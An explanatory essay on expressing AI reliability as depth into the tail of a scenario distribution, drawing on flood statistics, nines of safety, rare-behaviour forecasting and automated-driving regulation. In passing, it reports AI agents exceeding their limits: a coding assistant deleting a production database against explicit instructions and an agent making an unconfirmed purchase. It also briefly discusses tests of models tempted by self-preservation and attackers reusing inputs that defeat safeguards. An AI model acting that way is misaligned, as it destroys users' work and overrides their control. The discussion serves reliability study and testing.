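# Can AI Reliability Be Reported as Depth into the Tail of a Scenario Distribution?

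## What depth into a tail means

A reliability claim for an AI system describes how often and how badly the system fails across the situations it meets in use. A tester can express such a claim as a position in a distribution. The tester assigns a probability to each situation the system may face, sorts the situations from best handled to worst, and reports how close to the worst end serious failures begin. For example, the tester might report no serious failures except in the worst one in a million cases. Statisticians call the thin far end of a distribution its tail, and depth measures how far into the tail the claim reaches.

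The idea is older than AI. Hydrologists use it for floods, and safety engineers use it for aircraft. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, adopted it more recently. They did so largely because they usually report an average score on a fixed set of test questions, which predicts rare failures poorly.

### Why averages fall short

An early version of the complaint appears in the forum post *Humans are very reliable agents*, where alyssavance (2022) asked why self-driving cars had lagged so far behind AI for language and image generation. Her answer was that benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, measure a model's average performance, while driving requires a model to match people's worst-case performance. A program that reads 99.9 percent of handwritten digits correctly has nearly solved its task, but a car that crashes on one trip in a thousand is dangerous.

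Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and browsers, have made the point more pressing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists failures of systems that had looked capable in internal assessments, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database against explicit instructions and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A mean success rate counts a botched file format and a deleted file as the same kind of failure. It can also be the same for an agent that always fails on the same few tasks and one that fails at random. The paper combines its reliability metrics into one overall score but deliberately leaves out safety violations. If they were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent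 would still score well.

The problem persists in better models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Test sets can also be too small to catch rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets for language models usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that reliably refuses forbidden requests, except on about one prompt in every hundred million, where it will probably comply. A test on a million prompts would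 most likely miss all of these and give a perfect average, which would be no help in anticipating the hundred or so that the model would meet over ten billion prompts in use.

### The terms

A *scenario* is one situation the system may face: a prompt, a conversation, a task for an agent or a traffic situation. The *base distribution* gives every scenario its probability, and "rare" always means rare under that distribution. A *risk score* is a number for how badly the system does in a scenario, or how close it comes to failing, with higher numbers for worse. Write X for a scenario drawn at random from the base distribution and R(X) for its risk score. The remaining terms follow:

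- The *exceedance probability* of a threshold t is the share of scenarios whose score lies above it: p(t) = P(R(X) > t).
- The *depth* of t is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale: d(t) = −log₁₀ p(t).
- The *tail quantile* at depth d is the score that only a share 10⁻ᵈ of scenarios exceeds. It runs the calculation backwards, from a share to a score.

For a language model, the risk score can be a probability. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One behaviour they tested was giving instructions for making chlorine gas. If one prompt in a million has more than a 1 percent chance of producing those instructions, a threshold of 1 percent lies at depth 6.

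Depth is also the count of nines in a success rate, which is how many engineers prefer to put it.

| Depth | One scenario in | Share above the threshold | Share not above it | Depth in natural logs | Expected number above, in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 90% (one nine) | 2.3 | 100 million |
| 2 | 100 | 1% | 99% (two nines) | 4.6 | 10 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1 million |
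| 4 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 9.2 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.000001% | 99.999999% | 18.4 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 99.9999999% | 20.7 | 1 |

The natural-log column is there because Schwarzer and Niekum define depth with natural logarithms, so that one task in eʸ reaches depth y. Their figures are about 2.3 times larger than base-10 figures for the same rarity. The two scales are easy to confuse, and the resulting error is large. Depth 14 is one task in 1.2 million on their scale but would be one in a hundred trillion in base 10.

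### Two forms of report

In the threshold form, a tester can fix a failure threshold and state the depth at which the system crosses it, as in "The chance of a harmful answer stays below 1 percent until the worst prompt in ten thousand." In the fixed-depth form, she can fix a depth and state the risk score there, as in "At the worst prompt in a million, the chance of a harmful answer is 10 percent." Both statements can be read from the same curve of risk score against depth.

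It does matter, as two invented systems show. The entries are elicitation probabilities.

| | Worst prompt in 100 (depth 2) | Worst in 10,000 (depth 4) | Worst in a million (depth 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| System B | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

With a threshold of 1 percent, both systems have a reported depth of 4, even though A is five times worse than B at depth 6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 percent moves A only to a depth of about 3.4, if its curve is smooth, but moves B to depth 2. The event reported for B is then a hundred times more common, although the system hasn't changed. Where the curve is flat, the reported depth depends heavily on the exact threshold, and a reader who sees only the depth can't tell how sensitive it is.

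The fixed-depth form is useful only with a graded score. If every scenario either passes or fails, the tail quantile is "pass" down to some depth and "fail" below that, so it adds no information to the threshold form.

Both forms are in use under other names. Jones and colleagues call the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold the "behavior frequency", and the highest elicitation probability among n queries the "worst-query risk". They estimate the worst-query risk by the score that one query in n exceeds, which is the tail quantile. The actual worst of n queries varies by chance and will be somewhat above or below that quantile.

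Some agent benchmarks have started to print tail figures next to the mean. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the fraction of runs that reach a reward of 0.9, a threshold figure, along with the mean of the worst fifth of runs. The second number is related to the tail quantile, but it averages all the scores beyond a given depth instead of reading the score at that depth, so it also reflects how bad the very worst runs are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes also publishing results for the worst tenth of subjects on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that averages over many subjects. These changes are welcome but shallow, since the worst tenth is depth 1 and the worst fifth is depth 0.7.

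### Floods, nines and the riskiest prompt

The best-known tail claim is the "100-year flood". Hydrologists use a river's highest flow in each year to estimate the probability that it will reach or exceed a given flow in any one year. In an example from the United States Geological Survey's *100 year flood*, a flow of 15,000 cubic feet per second at one site has a 1 in 100 chance each year, so its recurrence interval, or return period, is 100 years. In the terms above, the scenario is a year, the risk score is the year's peak flow, and 15,000 cubic feet per second is the tail quantile at depth 2, which hydrologists call a "flood quantile". In the threshold form, we start with an existing levee and estimate how often the river will overtop it.

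Return periods have long misled people. Many think that after a "100-year flood" the next one is a century away, but a rare flood doesn't lower the odds for the following year. Others take the 1 percent annual chance to be the chance for the whole century. The chance of at least one such flood in 100 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent; Earth Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* gives 64. USGS notes that scientists also recompute the 100-year level as data come in, especially after a huge flood, and when dams or new building change how the river behaves. A depth figure for an AI system goes out of date at least as quickly, because developers change their systems much faster than anyone changes a river.

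In *Nines of safety*, Terence Tao (2021) proposed the "nine" as a general unit for the probability of avoiding a bad outcome. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure probability, which is the same quantity as depth. Tao argued that percentages are hard to compare near the top of the scale. Raising a success rate from 98 to 99 percent halves the failure rate and gains 0.3 nines, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent gains only about 0.01. The logarithm is useful when several safeguards are combined, because their nines can be added. A filter that catches 90 percent of a system's failures adds one nine, however many the system had before, provided that the filter's misses are independent of how the failures arise.

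The number of nines depends on the unit of exposure. Tao notes that more people or more time means fewer nines. Safety engineers include the unit in the target. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's goal of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is depth 9 with an hour of flight as the scenario. Without a clearly defined unit, the depth is ambiguous. alyssavance starts from one death per 100 million miles of American driving, assumes 100 decisions per mile, and arrives at one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The same drivers and deaths therefore give depth 8 per mile and depth 10 per decision. A commenter replied that most of those decisions are not matters of life and death, because a driver can correct a bad one with the next. This is a fair objection, and it applies to any agent whose work might be scored by step instead of by task.

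With language models, researchers became interested in depths that no test had reached. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest ones in a large deployment, and Schwarzer and Niekum train models so that such forecasts are more accurate. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down.

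### From depth to a number of failures

The expected number of failures over N uses at depth d is N × 10⁻ᵈ. A system that fails in one scenario in a million will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Calling it "six nines" reliable makes it sound safer than reporting the 1,000 failures does, though both describe the same failure rate.

The expected number of failures is the same whether or not the failures are related, so long as the uses follow the base distribution. The chance of having no failures does depend on how they are related. For independent uses, Tao's rule of thumb is that repeating an activity m times removes about log₁₀ m nines, so going from a day to a year removes about 2.6. A system at depth 6 per use is therefore at about depth 3 for a batch of a thousand uses. Over a million uses the rule gives zero nines, and the exact chance of at least one failure is 63 percent,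 by the same arithmetic as the flood.

The rule is too pessimistic if failures cluster. Tao imagines a workforce in which trained workers always perform a task flawlessly and untrained workers always fail. If one worker in ten is untrained, picking a worker at random gives one nine of safety, however many times that worker repeats the task. Clustering doesn't change the average number of failures, but it means there are usually none and occasionally a great many.

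Multiplying the tail probability at a given depth by the number of uses estimates the number of failures only if crossing the threshold is itself a failure. This matters when the risk score is an elicitation probability. Suppose a model crosses the 1 percent threshold at depth 6. Over a billion uses, about 1,000 prompts will each have more than a 1 percent chance of producing a bad answer. If each is just above the threshold, together they will produce about ten bad answers. The other 999,999,000 prompts can also produce bad answers. If each has a one in ten million chance, they will add about a hundred, all from prompts that count as safe under the threshold. Jones and colleagues handle this with a separate quantity, the "aggregate risk", which is the chance that at least one of n prompts yields a bad answer when the model responds once to each.

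### Whose ranking puts a scenario in the tail

"The worst one case in a million" has two meanings, which can give very different numbers. A tester can rank scenarios by an outside measure, such as how rare the conditions are or how hard people find the task, and report how far up that ranking the system copes. Civil engineers do this with a design flood, choosing a flood of a given rarity and building for it. The 1 percent flood became the regulatory standard in the United States because, according to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, officials saw it as a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. Alternatively, a tester can rank scenarios by the system's own risk score. The worst cases are then the ones the system handles worst, however ordinary they look, and depth restates the failure rate on a logarithmic scale. Defining depth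 as an exceedance probability of the risk score uses this second kind of ranking.

For a levee, ranking floods by rarity gives the same order as ranking them by difficulty. Higher water is both rarer and harder to hold back, and a levee that withstands the 100-year flood will normally withstand the 10-year flood too. But even in hydrology, rarity and difficulty don't always match. USGS warns that a 100-year storm does not always cause a 100-year flood, because heavy rain on dry ground may run off harmlessly while lighter rain on soaked soil does not. Ranking years by rainfall therefore gives a different order from ranking them by the river's response.

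A hypothetical customer-service assistant handles a million typical requests, which experienced staff rank by difficulty. The assistant fails on the ten hardest, which are complicated refund disputes. It also fails on all 10,000 requests in which a customer who has placed two orders on one day asks to change a delivery address. Staff rank these requests near the middle.

Ranking requests by difficulty can make a system seem more or less reliable than it is if the system fails on some ordinary requests. A tester who assumes that an assistant able to handle hard requests can also handle easy ones will test only the hard end. She finds failures only among the ten hardest requests in a million and reports depth 5. A stricter colleague works upward from the easiest request, stops at the first failure, around the midpoint, and reports depth 0.3. The assistant actually fails on 10,010 requests in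 a million, the ten hardest and 10,000 easier ones, which is depth 2. Over a billion uses, that makes about ten million failures, whereas a reader would have expected 10,000 from the first report and 500 million from the second.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) gives some evidence on how often AI systems behave like this assistant and not like a levee. It ranked eighteen Vietnamese state exams by the average mark of the human candidates and again by the marks of several models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, three open models scored 0.04, 0.02 and 0.35 against the human order, and five closed models scored between −0.14 and 0.22. People found Mathematics 2025 the hardest, with a mean of 4.78 out of 10, but one of the open models got full marks on it. With only eighteen exams, the study could miss a modest real agreement, but a tester would need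 strong agreement to infer a model's weak spots from human difficulty.

Kelly and colleagues' results on easy questions support the same conclusion. They chose questions for their simplicity and for how surprising it would be if a leading model failed, so their error rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. But the results do show that models fail on tasks that would look safe if ranked by human difficulty. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, on tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

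An outside ranking can still help an operator decide when to use a system. If she knows that a delivery robot copes with rain up to a certain intensity, she can keep it indoors when the forecast is worse. Depth by the system's own risk score would let the manager of the customer-service desk predict about ten million failures in a billion requests, but it wouldn't help her decide which requests to send to a human.

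## Choosing the base distribution, and who chooses it

A depth describes a system together with a base distribution. If some kinds of scenario become more common, the depth changes, even though the system handles each scenario as it did before.

Suppose a system fails on one in ten million ordinary scenarios, but on half of all scenarios of one unusual kind, such as requests that switch between two languages mid-sentence. If the unusual kind has a share s of the base distribution, the overall chance of failure is

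p = (1 − s) × 10⁻⁷ + s × 0.5

| Share of the unusual kind | Chance of failure | Depth | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 7.0 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 6 in 10 million | 6.2 | 600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.1 in a million | 5.3 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 500,000 |

A tester who didn't know that the unusual kind of scenario existed would report the first row. The unusual kind causes half of all failures when its share is only one in five million. When its share is well above that, ordinary scenarios cause few of the failures, and a tenfold error in the share changes the depth by one.

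Errors of that size are easy to make. If the true share is one in a million, a random sample of 100,000 past requests has a 90 percent chance of containing no examples. A tester can learn very little from n records about anything much rarer than one in n. To claim depth 6, she therefore needs to know which kinds of scenario occur about once in a million, as well as how the system handles them.

Software engineers have long called the base distribution an "operational profile". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues) describes reliability as a "user-centred" property because it depends on what users do, and builds the profile explicitly into its estimates. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) does the same for automated vehicles.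 It defines the probability of failure per scenario as the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios in which the vehicle fails. This sum is the exceedance probability for a pass/fail score, and it cannot be calculated until someone supplies the distribution.

### Where the probabilities come from

Testers have six main sources to draw on, and often combine them.

| Source | Covers | Leaves out | Who can inspect it |
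|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What users really ask, in the right proportions | Future users, new products, changed habits | The developer and anyone it lets in |
| Public chat data | Real conversations that people agreed to share | Most confidential and commercial work | Anyone |
| Parameterised templates | All combinations of the listed parameters | Situations without a template, and usually the probabilities | Anyone, once published |
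| Model-generated scenarios | As many scenarios as the tester can pay for, including ones no log contains | Whatever the generator rarely writes, and real frequencies | Anyone with the generator and its settings |
| Traffic records | How often other drivers brake or cut in, and how sharply | Very rare events and other roads | The owner, though some sets are public |
| Expert judgement | Events that nobody has recorded yet | Reliable probabilities | Anyone, if the experts write down their reasons |

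Usage logs come closest to what a forecast needs, but they cover past users of an earlier version of the product, and privacy keeps most outsiders from seeing them. Carmakers' test mileage presents a similar problem. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) notes that companies generally keep such results confidential, and that regulators who audit them find the datasets too large to reanalyse easily. Outsiders can study public chat data, but it covers only people who were willing to be recorded. In its work on simulating deployment, OpenAI has compared usage logs with public chat data from the WildChat collection.

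Templates are common in automated driving. The Japanese framework starts from a description in words, such as "another vehicle cuts in", adds a range for each parameter (the vehicles' speeds and the gap between them), and picks specific values to get a scenario that a simulator can run. The ranges don't show how likely each value is. A tester who draws evenly from them has chosen a uniform distribution, perhaps without noticing, and will see far more extreme cut-ins than any driver does.

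The Foretellix CTO Blog, from a company that works on verifying automated vehicles, proposes a similar grid for testing whether AI models behave as intended. It crosses the type of temptation with the model's role. In an illustrative table, the failure rate is 0.5 percent for an AI chief executive tempted by profit, 1.1 percent for an assistant tempted by self-preservation, and 5.2 percent for a researcher tempted by reputation. With equal weights, the average is 2.3 percent. If 98 of every 100 real cases involved the assistant and one involved each of the other two, the average would be 1.1 percent. The grid serves its purpose of finding weak spots, but the overall rate depends on weights that it doesn't include.

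Zhao and colleagues point out that a tester can try every cell in a grid, reaching 100 percent coverage, and still not know how often the system will fail in use. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these could leave users no better off. But Zhao and colleagues add that tests on a grid can support a reliability estimate if the tester knows how probability is spread between the cells and within them. In practice that means letting experts list the kinds of scenario, using templates or a model to produce examples of each, and taking each kind's share of the distribution from logs.

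### RareTrap: a distribution built from a surrogate model

A tester can also build a distribution from scratch, so that every prompt has a definite probability. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RareTrap, which uses one language model, the surrogate, to produce prompts for another, the target.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold a long list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. RareTrap uses the surrogate's embeddings in four steps:

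1. Draw 200 random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, rotate those numbers in a way that is fixed for that position, and map the result into the space of the surrogate's embeddings.
3. At each position, pick the token whose embedding lies nearest.
4. Turn the 40 tokens into text and send it to the target.

The point for position ℓ is e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^½ Q R_ℓ z. Here z is the random draw, R_ℓ is the rotation, Q maps into the embedding space, and μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings. The researchers draw Q and the rotations at random once and keep them fixed. Each possible prompt then corresponds to a region of draws, and the prompt's probability is the probability that z lands in that region. The target can be a closed commercial model, because the method needs only its responses.

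The paper uses two risk scores, both for behaviours that waste computing power. The first is the length of the response in tokens, with a threshold of 20,000. The second measures repetition as 1 minus the product of the fractions of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct, with a threshold of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the open-weight models, the researchers always took the most likely next token, so a given prompt always produced the same response and all the randomness came from the choice of prompt.

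They first ran 200 prompts. If at least 20 crossed the threshold, as happened in 16 of the 40 open-weight evaluations, they reported that share. Otherwise they switched to splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. No main run needed more than 3,700 responses. In four configurations they compared the method with direct sampling, and the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95 percent interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

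The table gives the share of prompts that drove each of the twelve models past 20,000 tokens.

| Model tested | Surrogate: the model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B | Surrogate: Qwen2.5-0.5B | Depth with Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | – | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% | – | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% | – | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% | – | 1.0 |
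| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% | – | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% | – | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.3% | – | 1.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% | – | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% | – | 2.4 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | – | 0.13% | 0.67% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | – | 0.034% | – | 3.5 |

On repetition, which the researchers measured only for the ten open-weight models, the estimates ran from 0.04 percent to 100 percent.

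Building prompts from a surrogate model's embeddings can make a large difference. Nemotron-Nano-9B overran on 54.5 percent of prompts built from its own embeddings and 0.93 percent of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's, a factor of 59, or 1.8 units of depth, at the same threshold. Neither choice is consistently harsher, since Mistral and OLMo did worse on prompts built from the surrogate's embeddings.

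Comparisons between models also change with the surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B overran 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, but only 13 times as often with Qwen2.5-0.5B. On repetition, the two models were nearly equal with the first surrogate, but Nemotron was seven times worse with the second.

Even with a fixed surrogate, the tester still has to choose the settings. For Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate, the overrun rate fell from 1.0 percent with 20 token positions to 0.39 percent with 40 and 0.086 percent with 80. The paper advises holding these settings constant in any comparison. RareTrap's mapping also tends to produce a harsher test than a simpler mapping that ignores the embeddings' spread. With the same 100 random draws, the median response of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 2,369 tokens under the simpler mapping to the 20,003-token limit under RareTrap's,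 though OLMo's median fell from 125 tokens to 70.

The prompts are strings of characters from several scripts with no clear request. Many of the long responses correctly identify the text as unreadable, propose asking for clarification, and then continue for thousands of tokens. Claude's provider blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts with a safety filter. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen nothing.

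Eshra and colleagues present their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". To estimate prevalence, an operator would need to know how often such strings reach the model. If one real prompt in 100,000 looked like these, such prompts would push GPT-5.4 past 20,000 tokens on about one prompt in eight million, but nobody has measured how common they are. The method is more useful for comparing models on a test that anyone can reproduce, provided the comparison uses several surrogate distributions. Eshra and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution, a robustness requirement that doesn't depend on a forecast of use.

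### "Reasonably foreseeable" traffic

Automated driving has gone further in turning records into a distribution, partly because the law requires something like it. A United Nations regulation in force since January 2021 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. It forbids them from causing any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but gives no number for either term.

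The developer makes the first choice by defining the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Zhao and colleagues describe this domain as an operational profile without the probabilities. Shrinking the domain can raise the depth without improving the system. In the opening example, declaring the unusual kind out of scope would raise the depth from 3.3 to 7. This is legitimate if the system actually stays out of those situations, so the Japanese framework requires a vehicle to detect whether it is inside its domain and to have a fallback for leaving it. A chatbot's developer can also declare some uses out of scope, but users can still type whatever they like.

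Within the domain, engineers use traffic data to decide which situations are foreseeable. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for automated driving on limited-access highways, has an annex on whether traffic data suffice to develop parameter ranges. In the procedure set out by the Japanese framework, engineers record traffic with instrumented cars and fixed cameras, pick out every cut-in, and measure the speeds and distances. They then estimate how often each combination occurs, accounting for correlations such as that between the gap and the difference in speed. Combinations more probable than some threshold count as reasonably foreseeable.

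That threshold is the percentile a reader would want to know. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association says only that it should reflect factors such as social acceptability. The numbers come from researchers. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, report that two earlier teams used ranges containing, for example, 99 percent of the probability. Their own method starts from a rate per hour of driving. If a type of scenario occurs n times an hour and the chosen limit is ε per hour, the range must contain a share 1 − ε/n of all cases.

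Their data came from one car, in which 20 drivers each covered a 50-kilometre route six times, for 63 hours in total. The data include 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead braking and 297 of a vehicle cutting in.

| Type of scenario | Cases per hour | Share inside the range at 0.1 per hour | Share inside at 0.01 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 99.51% (depth 2.3) | 99.95% (depth 3.3) |
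| Vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 97.88% (depth 1.7) | 99.79% (depth 2.7) |

The researchers set the two limits themselves to illustrate the method. Even the stricter one is lenient for a fleet. It places the limit of "foreseeable" at an event that happens once in 100 hours of driving, which would happen ten times an hour across a thousand cars on the road.

At the stricter limit of 0.01 per hour, 63 hours of driving should contain less than one case beyond the boundary, so the boundary's position depends on the statistical model. De Gelder and Op den Camp tried two models. One smooths the whole set of recorded cases and gave an upper limit of 5.41 metres per second squared for the braking of the vehicle ahead. The other fits a curve to the hardest tenth of the braking cases and gave 3.36. Part of the difference arises because the first model sets limits on several parameters jointly. Even so, a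 car that can handle braking only up to 4 metres per second squared would fail under the first model and pass under the second.

Japan's simulation tests for the UN regulation use fixed ranges instead of percentiles. The vehicle ahead may brake at up to 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), far harder than either of those limits. But the simulated road is straight and flat with full grip, so the tests include no wet bends. Under the Japanese framework, these ranges are a baseline, adjusted to the applicant's intended operating conditions.

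A foreseeable range limits the depth a tester can claim. Suppose a car passes every possible test inside a range that holds 99.51 percent of braking cases. If nobody has tested the other 0.49 percent, the car might fail in all of them, so the tests alone establish a depth of only 2.3 for that type of scenario. The tester can claim more only with evidence from outside the range. The "preventable" condition removes more cases, because the Japanese framework's pass/fail evaluation excludes collisions that a competent and careful driver couldn't have avoided, even though people in the car would still count them as crashes.

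### Who should choose

These choices can determine whether a vehicle is allowed on the road. For example, *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) proposes three go/no-go decisions for road approval and takes its test scenarios from real driving data.

The developer is the obvious candidate to choose the distribution, because it holds the logs and knows what it is about to release. It also needs accurate forecasts to plan for the failures it will have to deal with. But a published depth helps sell the product. In the opening example, switching between two plausible shares for one unusual kind changes the depth by almost three units, and gaining that much would otherwise take a lot of engineering. As long as the logs stay private, outsiders can't tell whether the developer got a share wrong by mistake or chose it to increase the depth.

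A regulator can demand the logs and make every company use the same distribution. Its officials are more likely to be blamed for an accident they allowed than for a useful product they delayed, so they have a reason to choose harsh distributions. Lobbying favours milder ones. Officials can also avoid the argument by leaving the number out, as in the UN regulation. Once a regulator publishes a distribution, developers will tune their systems to it, so the regulator needs to update it regularly and include some test scenarios that developers haven't seen.

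Universities, test laboratories and standards committees don't sell the system, and their reputations depend on getting the distribution right. But without access to logs they have to rely on public or synthetic data, as RareTrap does, and many need money or expertise from the industry they assess. They also vary in how independent they are. The carmakers' own association wrote the Japanese framework, while ISO drafts standards in technical committees open to its national members. Pooling data helps. SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving, has a project that collects traffic data, develops scenarios from it and defines safety criteria, so companies need not each start from private records.

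Insurers have perhaps the best incentive to get the distribution right. An insurer that underestimates the failure rate loses money on claims, and one that overestimates it loses customers to cheaper rivals. But insurers weight failures by what the policy pays, which leaves out harm to people who can't claim and losses above the policy's limit. They also have few claims to learn from when a system is new, and little reason to share their claims data.

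Outside pressure affects how carefully anyone does this work. The Foretellix CTO Blog observes that a bad enough accident can bankrupt a maker of automated vehicles and send somebody to jail, which makes expensive testing rational, and asks what would give AI developers a similar incentive. The company has a commercial interest in more verification, but the question is fair. A developer that faces no penalty for reporting a wrong depth has little reason to look for the unusual kinds of scenario that would lower it.

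Several parties can split the choice between them. If the developer publishes a failure rate for each kind of scenario, separately from the shares, others can put in their own shares. In the opening example, a hospital that expects the unusual kind once in 10,000 requests can work out that its depth is 4.3. A regulator could specify which kinds the list must include, and an auditor could check the shares against a sample of the logs. Splitting the choice this way would remove much of the benefit of picking a flattering distribution. It doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought to list, and each rate is still an average over whatever examples the tester used for that kind.

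### When an adversary chooses the inputs

All of this assumes that scenarios arrive with some stable frequency, but an attacker looks for an input that works and sends it repeatedly. The Foretellix CTO Blog says that rates "stop being meaningful" when an adversary deterministically exploits the worst case. For example, a system might fail half the time on one unusual kind of scenario that makes up one in a million of the scenarios it receives from the public. Its depth is 6.2 for the public but 0.3 for an attacker who knows about that kind and sends nothing else. If he posts the input online, that kind's share among all users may rise to one in a thousand within days, which would reduce the public's depth to 3.3.

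The blog replies that much of the work on AI behaviour resembles safety more than security. When developers train a mostly well-behaved model to cope with awkward situations, nobody is choosing those situations to defeat it, so it makes sense to ask how often they occur. The post concedes that defending against an already misaligned model is closer to security, because the model itself may look for gaps in the defences. The reply therefore covers accidents but not deliberate attacks.

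Dong and colleagues defend probabilities on different grounds. They argue that a model could pass a strict worst-case test only if it withstood every possible alteration of every input, which is very rarely achievable. Operators accept some risk in every practical application, so they learn more from the proportion of inputs that cause errors than from knowing that at least one does. This is a good argument against using the worst case as the only standard, but it doesn't provide a base rate for attacks.

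Depth is a poor guide to how long a capable attacker would need to find a failure. Someone who draws prompts at random from a distribution with depth 6.2 will need about 1.7 million attempts on average, but real attackers do much better than random. Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that break a model, moves quickly towards whatever has succeeded so far. Eshra and colleagues point out that such a search shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely failure is.

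Usage logs contain attacks, and a tester can include them at the rate they occurred. The resulting depth fairly describes the mix of users when the logs were collected, but one successful trick can make it obsolete. ISO 34502 excludes misuse and cybersecurity from its scope, which avoids this problem. That exclusion is reasonable for a highway system, where most danger comes from ordinary traffic, but it would be a serious omission for a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, because a single successful attack may be enough to cause the harm. For such harms, a developer can report how much time and expertise skilled attackers needed to get past its safeguards, and keep that result separate from the depth for ordinary use.

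## Choosing what counts as failure

Once a tester has a base distribution, she has to decide which outcomes count as failures and what unit to count them in. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes these decisions for an assistant that answers questions about bills. The company accepts the assistant only if it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of billing-dispute conversations contain a failure of severity 3 or higher. Such failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is settled. The 2.5 percent threshold is hypothetical and shallow, at depth 1.6. Changing the severity level or the unit would change the measured rate, even for the same assistant.

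### Pass or fail, or a graded score

A pass/fail score is the easiest to count, but the tester still has to decide how to score borderline outcomes such as refusals. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that sorted the responses of three families of language models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided questions less often and gave plausible wrong answers more often. Whether they became more reliable depends partly on whether avoiding a question counts as a failure. If only wrong answers count as failures, an assistant that refuses everything can reach any depth.

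A graded score distinguishes an awkward phrase from a leaked account number, and it makes the fixed-depth form of report useful. But someone has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another. In their study of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues give rule violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones.

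### Where to put the severity threshold

Two invented systems show how much the threshold matters.

| | Mild or worse | Severe | Mild failures in a billion uses | Severe failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 in 1,000 (depth 3) | 1 in 10 million (depth 7) | about 1 million | 100 |
| System B | 1 in 10,000 (depth 4) | 1 in 100,000 (depth 5) | 90,000 | 10,000 |

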